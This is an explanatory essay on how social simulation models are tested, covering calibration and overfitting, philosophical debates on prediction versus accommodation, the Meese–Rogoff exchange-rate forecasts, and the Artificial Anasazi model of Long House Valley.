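# Explaining the past and predicting the unknown as tests of social simulation models

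## What it means for a simulated society to explain or to predict

A social simulation is a computer model that generates social outcomes from rules for how simulated people, households or groups behave. The builder writes the rules, sets a starting situation and runs the program. The output may be a population curve over several centuries, a map of who lives next to whom, or the share of a crowd that ends up cooperating. Researchers have built such models of epidemics, traffic jams, stock prices, voting and the settlement of valleys.

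Many social simulations are agent-based models, in which many actors, called agents, follow individual rules and their interactions produce the overall pattern. Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, lists the usual features of these models. The agents differ from one another, nobody directs them from above, they interact mostly with their neighbours, and they follow simple rules using limited information.

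Modellers can test a social simulation by checking whether it reproduces a history its builder already knew, or whether it predicts outcomes the builder did not know. Reproducing a known history is weaker evidence, because the builder can adjust the model until it gives the right answer. Modellers disagree about how much weaker this evidence is, and about whether a simulation has to predict anything to be worth having.

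### Cooperation as a game

Much of the work on simulated cooperation starts from games, meaning small situations with exactly specified choices and payoffs. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a common set of payoffs, with the row player's points first in each cell:

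| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, if the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting scores higher either way, and the same is true for the column player, so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. The order is T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. In 1950, Merrill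 Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess against the other. Repetition changes the game because a player can respond to a defection in the next round.

The public goods game puts a similar conflict to a larger group. In the version that Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran in Zurich, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, the giver included, so a player earns

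20 − own gift + 0.4 × (sum of all four gifts).

A gift of one token therefore costs the giver 0.6 and brings the group as a whole 1.6. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 44. People who play this game over several rounds typically give a fair amount at first and then less and less.

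### A model small enough to work by hand

Fischbacher and Gächter wanted to know why giving declines. They asked 140 students to state in a table how much they would give for each average gift by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. About 55 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23 percent gave nothing whatever the others did. On average, the students only partly matched what others gave.

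A very small agent-based model follows from this. It has four agents, and in each round after the first, each agent gives a fixed share of the average gift the other three made in the round before. The model's builder sets two parameters, the average gift in the first round and this matching share. With a first gift of 10 tokens and a matching share of 0.8, the gifts run 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on. If the agents instead open with different gifts of 20, 12, 8 and 0 tokens, their second gifts are 5.3, 7.5, 8.5 and 10.7. The most generous agent becomes the least generous, but the group's average still drops from 10 to 8. The rule simplifies what people do. Fischbacher and Gächter found that their students revised their expectations of others gradually, whereas an agent always expects the others to repeat their last average gift.

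Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model's output matches known data. *Justine Effect* (2014), a report of a public goods experiment played for Czech crowns, supplies some data: average giving fell from 10.98 crowns in the first round to 2.98 in the sixth. Set the first gift to 10.98. The matching share then has to satisfy

10.98 × share⁵ = 2.98,

which gives 0.77. The calibrated model produces 10.98, 8.46, 6.52, 5.02, 3.87 and 2.98 crowns, and agrees with the record exactly at both ends.

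That agreement was certain before the program ran, because a builder can set two adjustable numbers to match any two positive figures. In another version of the game in the same experiment, players could punish one another, and average giving rose from 11.06 crowns to 12.38 by the last round. The model also reproduces that rise if the matching share is set slightly above one, although it contains no punishment.

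### Explanation

A simulation explains an outcome by establishing a possible causal chain from the set-up to the outcome through the mechanisms built into the model. In the matching model, for example, agents match only part of the gifts they see, so the next round's gifts are lower and there is less to match. If a model involves chance, a single run can show that a set-up could lead to an outcome, but many runs are needed to show how often it does.

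A simulation can reproduce past data and still explain it poorly if its mechanisms differ from the real ones. Troitzsch's *Validating Simulation Models* gives an example from German schools. In records from about 150 grammar schools in Rhineland-Palatinate, most schools had a teaching staff dominated by one sex in 1950, but by the early 1970s the staffs had become mixed. A simulation reproduced this change quite well from three assumptions: men and women were equally likely to fill vacancies overall, men stayed in their posts about twice as long, and a school that already had many women was somewhat more likely to receive another. But education ministry officials did not assign teachers at random. Staffs became mixed because schools began to teach boys and girls together, as most small towns could not afford separate schools. Troitzsch calls the result a nice prediction, "or at least retrodiction",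 and a poor explanation.

Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", but Epstein accepts that growing a pattern isn't enough to explain it. In this account, failing to generate the pattern rules out a model as an explanation, while success makes it only a candidate, possibly a weak one, and several candidates may fit equally well.

The decline in giving is an example. If the agents instead ignore one another, and each cuts its own gift by 23 percent a round as it learns that keeping tokens earns more, the model produces exactly the same figures from a different cause. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) treats disappointment among cooperative players and learning as the two main competing accounts of the decline, and supports learning. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment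 in which James Andreoni restarted the game and giving recovered, which learning alone cannot explain. Further fitting of the six averages could not settle the matter, but an experiment might. If the group included a player who gave generously whatever happened, the matching agents' gifts would level off while the learning agents' gifts would keep falling. Epstein likewise proposes laboratory work on individual behaviour to choose between models that fit equally well.

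### Prediction

In the strict sense, a model predicts if it reliably anticipates well-defined aspects of data that are not yet known, with useful accuracy. "Reliably" means that the model works under conditions somebody can state beforehand, and a single correct prediction is not enough to show this. "Not yet known" means unknown to the modeller, even if the fact itself is old. For example, a model of ancient farming makes a prediction about the past if it indicates where an unexcavated village lies and archaeologists then find it there.

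A prediction can concern a direction, a pattern, or the absence of some event, as well as a single number, provided that people can check it unambiguously afterwards. Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, separates three questions that are all called prediction. In the giving game, they would be what kinds of behaviour groups like this can show at all, whether giving in this particular group will fall, and how much this group will give in round six. Troitzsch argues that any good explanation answers the first question, but that many good explanations cannot answer the third. For example, a model of a stock market might have every mechanism right and still be unable to predict when a crash will happen, because nobody can supply it with the beliefs and intentions of every trader.

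Whether a model's accuracy is useful depends on how well simpler methods do. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) cites a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most visited location 70 percent of the time. Guessing that a person is at their usual location would therefore be right 70 percent of the time, and a model of human movement with the same score is no improvement. How accurate a model appears also depends on the measure used. The paper shows that, for one model of how widely a post spreads and one month of Twitter posts, one researcher could defensibly report the predictions as "extremely accurate" while another reported that 60 percent of the variation remained unexplained.

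"Predict" also has a much weaker sense, in which a model predicts whatever it outputs. The trust game shows how much the two senses can differ. One player, the sender, receives some money and may pass any part of it to an anonymous second player. The amount grows on the way, usually threefold, and the second player decides how much to return. If both care only about their own money, the second player returns nothing and the sender, foreseeing this, sends nothing. Game theorists call that the prediction for the game. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that when Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the game in 1995 with 32 pairs of students and $10 for each player, 30 of the 32 senders sent something. They sent $5.16 on average, and $4.56 came back.

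The result also held beyond one student sample. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) had 7,236 people in six countries play a similar game. Senders passed on 60 percent of their money on average, and the second players returned 34 percent of what they had available. The amount sent is a common measure of trust, but in this study it correlated most strongly with how much the same people gave to a stranger who could return nothing, so it partly reflects generosity.

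Careful researchers also use the weak sense of "predict". Fischbacher and Gächter computed a "predicted contribution" for each student in each round from the student's table and the expectation the student stated in that round. In three of their six sessions, the students filled in the table before playing the ten rounds. In the other three, they filled it in afterwards, when the contributions being "predicted" had already been made.

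A model can also predict, in the demanding sense, without explaining what it predicts. Troitzsch notes that Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses using a wrong model of the heavens.

### Four grades of test

Tesfatsion's *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models* distinguishes in-sample fitting, which compares the model with the data that went into it, from out-of-sample forecasting, which compares it with data that the builder withheld or acquired later. Withheld data and later data differ in what the builder could have known, and a four-grade scale separates them. The two middle grades are both held-out tests, which compare the model with existing data that the builder did not use to set the parameters.

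| Grade of test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Fit to the data used in building | Whether the model would match anything else |
| Held-out data the builder could see | Whether the builder changed the model, or picked among several, until the comparison came out well |
| Held-out data the builder could not see | Whether news of the outcome reached the model by another route (leakage), and whether the success would survive a change of circumstances |
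| Prospective prediction, fixed and recorded before anyone knows the outcome | Whether the success was luck, and whether the mechanism is the right one |

The matching model's agreement with the first and sixth rounds belongs in the top row. *Justine Effect* also reports the average over all six rounds, 6.11 crowns, which was not used in the calibration. The model's average is 6.30. A straight line between the first and sixth rounds gives 6.98, which is a suitable baseline, meaning a simple rule that a model must beat for its accuracy to mean anything. So the model contains some information about the shape of the decline. But its builder could see the 6.11 throughout. If the model had given 7.5, the builder could have added a third parameter and reported only the improved version.

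Hofman and colleagues call this hazard "human-in-the-loop overfitting". A model overfits when it matches chance patterns in one data set so closely that it does worse on new data. Here the cause is a person who keeps returning to the same held-out data, not a fault in the program. Hofman and colleagues recommend splitting plentiful data into one part to fit the models, one to compare them, and one to use only once, for the final score. That still depends on the builder's self-restraint. It is safer for an independent party to score competing models on agreed data by an agreed measure, an arrangement known as the common task framework, and safest if that party withholds the outcomes until the models are submitted.

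Hofman and colleagues ask researchers who claim to have confirmed a hypothesis to have preregistered it by depositing the model, the measure of success and the predictions in a public archive. The builder of the matching model could easily do this before a new group plays, by recording a matching share of 0.77 and the resulting prediction that giving in round six will be about 27 percent of giving in round one, with a stated margin of error. If the group's figure then came in at 27 percent, it would be a real success for the matching model, but also for the learning model, which predicts the same figure.

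## Why a fit to known outcomes is weaker evidence

Philosophers of science call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit evidence they already have. They disagree about whether such evidence supports the theory less than a successful prediction would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that luck cannot explain a theory's success in predicting a surprising result, so the theory must be true. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impress the ignorant but should carry no special weight with scientists.

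The modern argument for prediction is more modest than Whewell's. A match between a model and the facts supports the model only to the extent that an unsound model would probably have failed to match them. A model is sound if its mechanisms are close enough to the real ones for it to remain accurate in new cases.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose a reader thinks a simulation has a 20% chance of being sound. Its builder then tunes it to a historical record and reports a good match. After tuning, perhaps 90% of sound models would match, but so would 70% of unsound ones. Out of 100 such models, 18 of the 20 sound ones and 56 of the 80 unsound ones would match. That means 18 of the 74 matching models would be sound, so the match should raise the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 24%.

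If the builder instead publishes a prediction before anyone knows the outcome, the chance of success falls for a sound model, say to 0.6, because events outside the model can upset the result. It falls much further for an unsound model, say to 0.1. Now 12 sound models and 8 unsound ones succeed, and the reader's probability should rise to 0.60. Both results come from Bayes's theorem:

P(sound | match) = 0.2 × a / (0.2 × a + 0.8 × b),

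where a is the chance of a match if the model is sound and b the chance if it is not.

The figures are invented, but they show that a success can be stronger evidence even though a sound model is less likely to achieve it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of a to b, and Northcott's *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* makes this point central to the case for prediction. The ratio is about 1.3 for the tuned fit and 6 for the prediction. Seven independent tuned fits would raise the probability that the model is sound to only 0.59.

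A failed fit, however, counts against a model slightly more than a failed prediction does. The probability that the model is sound drops to 0.08 if the tuned model cannot match the record, and to 0.10 if the prediction fails. Failing to reproduce a known history even with every parameter free is therefore strong evidence against the model, which agrees with Epstein's view that such a failure rules a model out.

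The tuned fit is weak evidence entirely because an unsound model has a 0.7 chance of matching anyway. Tuning can raise that chance by fitting the model to accidents in the record, by letting the builder choose among many versions, and by leaving in place rival mechanisms that fit just as well.

### Fitting the accidents

Every record contains chance variation as well as the pattern of interest. Suppose average giving in a public goods game starts at 10 tokens and tends to fall by one token a round, but chance raises or lowers each round's average by one token. The recorded averages for five rounds are 11, 8, 9, 6 and 7. A researcher who does not know the underlying pattern could draw a flat line through these points, a sloping line, or a curve with enough bends to pass through all five.

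The most flexible curve fits the known rounds perfectly, but it predicts giving of 36 tokens in round six, when each player has only 20 to give. The sloping line misses every point by about a token and predicts 5.2 for round six, close to the true tendency of 5. The curve has overfitted, because its extra flexibility let it match random variation in the known rounds.

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out in 1973 how much a model should pay for its flexibility. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a model's score is

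log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term rewards a close fit, and the second takes off one point for each parameter. Under certain assumptions, the result is an unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data from the same source. If the accidents follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one token, the first term is minus half the sum of the squared errors, plus a constant that is the same for all the curves and can be left out.

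| Curve | Parameters (k) | Sum of squared errors | Akaike score | Forecast for round six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 14.8 | −8.4 | 8.2 |
| Sloping line | 2 | 4.8 | −4.4 | 5.2 |
| Curve through every point | 5 | 0 | −5.0 | 36 |

The sloping line has the best score, but by only 0.6 of a point, because five observations give little evidence about which curve is right. With more data, a real bend in the pattern would improve the fit by more than the penalty for the extra parameter, and the more complicated curve would rightly have the best score.

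The penalty is harder to apply to a social simulation, because k counts only the numbers a builder can set. In the matching model of giving, agents respond to the average gift, but the builder could have made them respond to the highest or the lowest. No count of parameters includes this free choice between rules. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, also point out that Akaike's result holds only under certain assumptions. They conclude that the formula cannot generally replace successful prediction, and that successful prediction supports and supplements the formula's proper use.

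A perfect fit does not always harm prediction the way it does here. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses cases of "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. A large number of parameters is therefore a reason to suspect that a model will predict poorly, but only a test on new data can confirm it.

### Choices that nobody records

A model builder who tries many versions and reports the best can overfit even if every version is simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from a 1959 paper by Leslie Kish. A study compared a large number of infant training experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting and adjustment to school. Several correlations were high, but with so many pairs, some would probably have been high by chance even if no training experience had any effect.

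Held-out data are the usual protection, but they become a weaker test each time a builder reuses them. Suppose a builder tunes a model on the first half of a record and checks it against the second half, and an unsound version has a 10 percent chance of passing. If the first version fails, the builder changes a rule and checks again. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 unsound versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With seven versions, it is about 52 percent.

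A published paper may describe only the version that passed. Readers then see a model that succeeded on data not used in the calibration, and may think the chance of a false success was 10 percent when it was 88 percent. Even if a builder with a sound idea were certain to find a passing version, the pass should raise a reader's probability that the idea is sound only from 0.20 to 0.22, slightly less than the 0.24 from the tuned fit.

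The 88 percent figure assumes that the versions pass or fail independently. Versions of one model usually resemble each other and tend to fail together, which lowers the figure. But a builder who looks at why a version failed and fixes that problem raises the chance of a pass with each attempt. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Information about the outcome can also enter the model without the builder's involvement, since a language model's training text may have included it.

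A builder who counts the attempts can correct for them by using a stricter test. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 10 percent across 20 independent versions, the test must be one that an unsound model would pass only about 0.5 percent of the time. But builders rarely know the true count, because it includes versions they abandoned after a glance at the output and versions other researchers had already tried on the same record.

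### Several mechanisms, one history

A fit can also mislead without any overfitting. In the simplest case, several mechanisms would each have produced the same record. Northcott gives the example of a rise in the dollar on a given day. Traders may have expected higher interest rates, reacted to good manufacturing figures or political trouble abroad, or taken profits after betting against the dollar. Each account fits the rise, so the rise is not evidence for one over another. In the terms used above, a and b are both close to 1.

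Adding detail to a theory does not necessarily show whether it is correct. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that the supply of money is the main cause of fluctuations in national income, and offered an explanation for the statistical link between the two. In 2000, Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer published a different explanation, in which households act with full economic rationality. Northcott reports that economists prefer the newer explanation because it meets the profession's standards for how a model should look, even though both fit the aggregate data equally well.

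Northcott argues for prediction on the grounds that plausible explanations after an event outnumber successful predictions before it. This is usually true, but it depends on rival models making different predictions, and the matching and learning models of giving make the same prediction for round six.

### Exchange-rate models of the 1970s

Economists learned in the early 1980s that a model's good fit to past data can be weak evidence that it will predict well. Three theories of exchange rates had become prominent after the major currencies began to float in 1973. They related the price of a foreign currency in dollars to differences between the two countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one of them added trade balances. These were equations, not simulations of individual people, but researchers judged them as builders often judge simulations, by how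 well they fit the period used to estimate them. They fit it reasonably well.

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, backtested exchange rate models, running them on past events as if the outcomes were unknown. They estimated each model on monthly data up to November 1976 and used it to forecast exchange rates one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time, up to June 1981, estimating the models and forecasting again each time. For the three models based on economic theory, they supplied the actual later values of the money supplies, interest rates and other inputs, which a real forecaster would not have, so that poor forecasts of the inputs could not explain a failure.

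The baseline was a random walk, here a forecast that the exchange rate will stay where it is today. In the main comparison, none of the three theories had a smaller typical error than this baseline for any of the four exchange rates at any horizon. Meese and Rogoff also tried six statistical techniques that extrapolate an exchange rate from its own past, and one that projects all the variables forward together. None of these generally did better than the random walk.

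In one variant, Meese and Rogoff replaced the money supplies in the equations with price levels, because the demand for money had been unstable. Each theory is named after the economists associated with it. The typical errors of the twelve-month forecasts, roughly in percent, were as follows:

| Exchange rate | No change | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
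| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against a basket of currencies | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The baseline's forecasts were also poor, with an error of 18 percent for the yen, but the theories' forecasts were worse, even with the true inputs.

Meese and Rogoff tried many other variants, and a few beat the baseline. The Hooper–Morton model did so by 2 percent for the currency basket at twelve months when it used the past year's inflation as its measure of expected inflation. Some combinations of two forecasts also beat the baseline one month ahead, but none did so for more than one exchange rate. A researcher who ran the same trials and published only the successful ones could have reported a success on held-out data.

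Overfitting may not explain the whole failure. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff took most of the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research on money demand and prices, instead of estimating them from the exchange-rate data, and tried a grid of plausible values. The models still failed to beat the baseline at horizons under twelve months, though a few did better at longer ones. This suggests that the problem was missing or mistaken mechanisms, or changes in the world such as the decade's oil shocks, rather than badly estimated coefficients. Meese and Rogoff did not claim to know which. Whatever the cause, the models' good fit to the earlier data had not revealed the problem.

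The result applies to particular models and years. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties* notes that the early studies covered a narrow range of theories, mostly from the 1970s. In a later paper, *Was it Real?*, Meese and Rogoff found that the models did "somewhat less badly" on data from the Reagan years. Still, according to Northcott, most studies have confirmed that forecasts of exchange-rate movements cannot outperform a random walk.

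### Whether the order of events matters

Many philosophers find it odd that a fit should count for less because of when the evidence arrived. Whether a set of rules implies a given population curve is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on whether the builder had seen the curve. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other ground for it, which makes the hypothesis stronger, and that a lucky guess without such a ground gains nothing from being made in advance.

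Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, uses two boys with bows to illustrate the intuition that a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a fit to known data. One boy shoots at a target on a barn and hits the bullseye, while the other shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bullseye around his arrow. People give the first boy more credit. But Lipton thinks the comparison, taken as it stands, confuses the theory with the theorist. Only a scientist who predicts risks embarrassment, but the theory would have been wrong if the data had been different, whether or not the scientist knew the data beforehand.

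A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why it can matter whether a hypothesis is stated before or after the outcomes it fits. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and predicts heads for the next toss. Another writes down 100 results before the first toss, gets the first 99 right, and has also put heads for the last. Both have stated the same hypothesis, but most people would trust the second person far more about the final toss, because nobody guesses 99 tosses by luck and this person must therefore have some reliable method.

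Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The advantage of the person who predicted them then nearly disappears, because anyone can see the pattern and judge directly whether it will continue. The order of events mattered in the original case because it was evidence about something hidden.

This is a good reply to the objection from logic. A reader who completely understood a simulation and knew every alternative to it might not need to ask how its builder arrived at it, but actual readers have only a program of many rules, a few graphs and an incomplete account of how the work was done. Whether the builder saw the outcome first matters to them because it affects how easily an unsound model could have produced the match. The probability b describes these readers' uncertainty, which is consistent with the laws of logic.

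Lipton reaches a similar view through what he calls the fudging argument. Scientists want a theory to be simple and to cover varied evidence, but these aims conflict. A scientist who already has the data may add a complication to capture one more fact, perhaps without noticing. Without knowing the result, the scientist would have no reason to do this and would not know which complication to add. Lipton compares this with a medical trial in which doctors judge more reliably because they do not know which patients received the drug.

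Lipton adds a second reason. Scientists have to take existing data as they find them, but they can choose which predictions to test, and they have a motive to choose ones that would be convincing if they came true. That makes predictions stronger evidence as a group. It doesn't show that any single observation would have counted for more if somebody had predicted it, which is what the fudging argument is meant to show.

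### When accommodation is harmless

If the trouble lies in hidden flaws, then accommodation without those flaws should be harmless. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) defend this conclusion in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggesting that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. In one of their examples, a woman measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. There is nothing wrong with her hypothesis, even though she built it entirely from the data.

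In Hitchcock and Sober's main example, two scientists end up with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie sees all of the data before she forms hers. If both propose the same theory, the difference in their methods is irrelevant to how well it will predict in future. The same is true if they propose different theories whose Akaike scores anyone can calculate and compare. But if an onlooker knows neither the theories nor how Penny and Annie reached them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and the onlooker has no such evidence about Annie.

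Most readers of a complicated simulation are closer to the onlooker's position. They can read the final rules but cannot easily count the choices that led to them, so they have to rely on indirect signs. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often each situation arises in science.

The inference from Penny's success also has a weakness, since it holds only if an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the second part of the data. That is plausible if the accidents are large, as in the example of the five rounds, where the bendy curve gave an impossible forecast. If the accidents are small, or the second part closely resembles the first, an overfitted theory might predict almost as well as a careful one, and we would learn little about Penny's method from her success. Annie could also estimate her theory from more data, so if she was careful, her forecasts might well be better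 than Penny's.

### Two defences of accommodation

*The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, Syrjänen's 2022 dissertation, accepts that overfitting, fudging and hunting for hypotheses are real problems, but argues that they don't justify a general preference for prediction. Prediction has problems of its own, the dissertation argues, and its advantage, if any, is modest. A larger amount of evidence that a theory was built to fit can often outweigh that advantage.

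Syrjänen argues that where many researchers compete over a long time, some will make successful predictions whether or not their theories are true. If 20 teams with unsound models each publish a forecast that has an independent 10 percent chance of success, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will succeed, and people are likely to remember that one. Recording a forecast in advance stops its author from revising it, but a reader still needs to know how many other forecasts there were.

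Syrjänen's conclusion is about science in general, and Syrjänen accepts that prediction has some advantage in limited circumstances. These circumstances are often present in social simulation, where model builders have many rules to choose from and few independent histories to test them on, and readers cannot see the discarded versions. Low-quality accommodation is therefore a likely enough explanation of a good fit for readers to take it seriously. Syrjänen's case is much stronger where a builder documents every choice and uses a method that penalizes flexibility.

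Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, goes further and argues that accommodation is better in one respect. Scientists who have announced a prediction have a motive to invent or distort data so that it comes true, while those who gather the data first lack that motive because they can change the theory to fit. Other things being equal, readers should therefore have more confidence in accommodated data than in predicted data. Dellsén cites an analysis of surveys in which 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and notes that the true share is probably higher.

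The size of this effect can be worked out with a rule that Dellsén borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When a reader is unsure whether a reported result is accurate, the probability of the hypothesis is a weighted average:

P(sound) = P(sound | success) × P(report accurate) + P(sound | no success) × P(report inaccurate).

In the earlier example, a successful prediction gave 0.60 and a failed one 0.10. If the reader is 98 percent confident in the report of success, the result is 0.59, and at 90 percent confidence it is 0.55. Confidence would have to fall below about 29 percent for the result to drop below the tuned fit's 0.24, even if the reader had no doubts about the data behind the fit.

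The example is not quite fair to Dellsén, who compares cases that are alike in every other respect and does not claim that accommodation is better overall. Dellsén holds that both advantages are usually present and that it is often not obvious which is larger. But the danger of fraud also depends on who collects the data. If a builder predicts an election and public officials count the votes, the builder cannot alter the result. If the builder also runs the experiment that tests the model, Dellsén's point deserves more weight, and an independent laboratory or open data would be the remedy.

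### When a fit can be strong evidence

In some ordinary cases, the data used to form a hypothesis also support it very well. The philosopher Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, puts each one back, and proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The draws strongly support this hypothesis even though it was based on them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes the same point with a class's average test score. Calculating the average from the students' scores guarantees a hypothesis that fits them, but is very unlikely to produce a false one.

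In each of these cases, nobody disputes the model, and the data only fill in a number. John Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the order of theory and evidence does not matter in itself. He also holds that data used to set a parameter support the finished version of a theory only if something else supports its core, and that such data do not usually support the core. In the matching model of giving, the recorded decline is good evidence that the matching share is about 0.77 if people give by matching, but almost no evidence that they do. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the tables in which Fischbacher and Gächter's students stated how they would respond to others.

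A fit can also be decisive when no rival explanation is plausible. Northcott cites the German hyperinflation of 1923, which economists explain by the rapid growth of the money supply. No other explanation is credible, so nobody demands that the theory first predict another hyperinflation. This is less common in social simulation, because model builders can usually think of several rules that would produce the same curve.

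The most useful case for a modeller is when a model with few adjustable parts matches many known facts that played no role in building it. In a famous example from physics, astronomers knew about the slow shift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's general theory of relativity, but Einstein is often credited with predicting it because the shift seems to have played no part in building the theory.

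The same can hold for a simulation. Suppose a builder sets one parameter from one series of data, does not change the rules, and compares the model with five other known patterns. A sound model has a 0.9 chance of matching each pattern, and an unsound one has a 0.5 chance. If the five results are independent, a sound model has a 0.59 chance of matching all of them, and an unsound one has a 0.03 chance. Starting again from 0.2, the probability that the model is sound rises to 0.83, compared with 0.60 after the single successful prediction.

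Both conditions are hard to meet. If the five patterns all follow from one underlying trend, they count as only one pattern, and the probability reaches only 0.31. For example, a population curve, a count of occupied houses and a total of food eaten would tend to rise and fall together, so a model that matched one would probably match all three. The builder must also choose the patterns before seeing the output. An unsound model with an even chance of matching each of 30 patterns would be expected to match about 15, and the builder could then select five of those as evidence for the model.

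## The Artificial Anasazi model and the population record of Long House Valley

Long House Valley covers 96 square kilometres of the Navajo reservation in northeastern Arizona. Maize farmers lived there for about three thousand years, until the last of them left around AD 1300. Archaeologists long called these people the Anasazi but now often call them Ancestral Pueblo, because modern Pueblo peoples descend from them. The Artificial Anasazi model is an agent-based simulation of the valley's households from AD 800 to 1350. Its builders wanted to know whether changes in climate and farmland could account for the growth, decline and disappearance of the population.

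*Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, published by Axtell, Epstein and colleagues in 2002, presents a version of the model fitted to the archaeological record. Researchers had used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare of the valley could have produced each year. The model takes these yields as input and simulates only the households. The population record comes from surveys of ruins, with five surface rooms or one pithouse counted as one household. The record is therefore an estimate, and assuming a different number of rooms per household would raise or lower much of it.

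### A household's year

Each agent is a household of five people who eat 160 kilograms of maize each per year, or 800 kilograms in all. Maize stands in for the whole diet, although the real inhabitants also ate beans, squash and wild foods. With the original settings, a household's year runs as follows:

1. The household harvests its plot. The amount depends on the type of land, the wetness of the year, the quality of that particular hectare and chance.
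2. It eats 800 kilograms and stores what is left, up to 1,600 kilograms, which is enough for two years.
3. In April, it adds its stored maize to the harvest it expects, which it bases on the previous one. If the total is too small to last the coming year, it moves. For example, a household with 300 kilograms in store and a last harvest of 450 kilograms has to move.
4. A household that moves takes the nearest plot that nobody farms or lives on and that should feed five people. It settles close to the plot, on less productive land, as near to water as it can. If no plot is good enough, it leaves the valley.
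5. From the age of 16, a household has a one in eight chance each year of splitting, when a daughter marries and starts a new household with a third of the stored maize. The old household dies at 30.

A household that survives to age 30 therefore founds about 14 × 0.125 = 1.75 others, so the population can grow by about three-quarters in each generation while there are free plots.

The published description leaves some details unclear. For example, it gives the daughter's age as 15 in one table and 16 in another. In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model to analyse it. The original paper described households eating from their stores month by month, but the original program ran in yearly steps, and Janssen's version does too.

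### Fitting the household counts

An earlier version of the model produced a population curve of roughly the right shape, but with far too many households. When the builders changed the household settings to reduce the number, the simulated population collapsed too early. Axtell and colleagues therefore made households differ, drawing each one's age at death, the age at which it stopped splitting and its yearly chance of splitting from ranges of values. The two ends of each range, the average harvest and the amount by which harvests varied made eight adjustable parameters.

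They then searched for the eight values that brought the simulated household counts closest to the record. They measured closeness in three ways from the yearly differences between the two counts. The first adds up the sizes of the differences, the second squares them to give large ones extra weight, and the third uses only the largest. They looked for both the best single run and the best average of 15 runs, since chance makes every run different.

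The simulated population followed the record closely, though it was too low in the first 200 years and somewhat too high at its peak just after 1100. But the comparison used the same data that went into building the model, which makes it the lowest of the four grades of test.

The model also reproduced some settlement patterns that the search had not used. As in the real valley, simulated settlements clustered along the boundaries between types of land, and the population moved northward over time. The match for individual settlements varied from year to year. These comparisons are held-out tests, though the builders had access to the real settlement data. The clustering is also weak evidence because the model's rules nearly guarantee it. A household that must live near its field but on poorer land will usually end up near a boundary.

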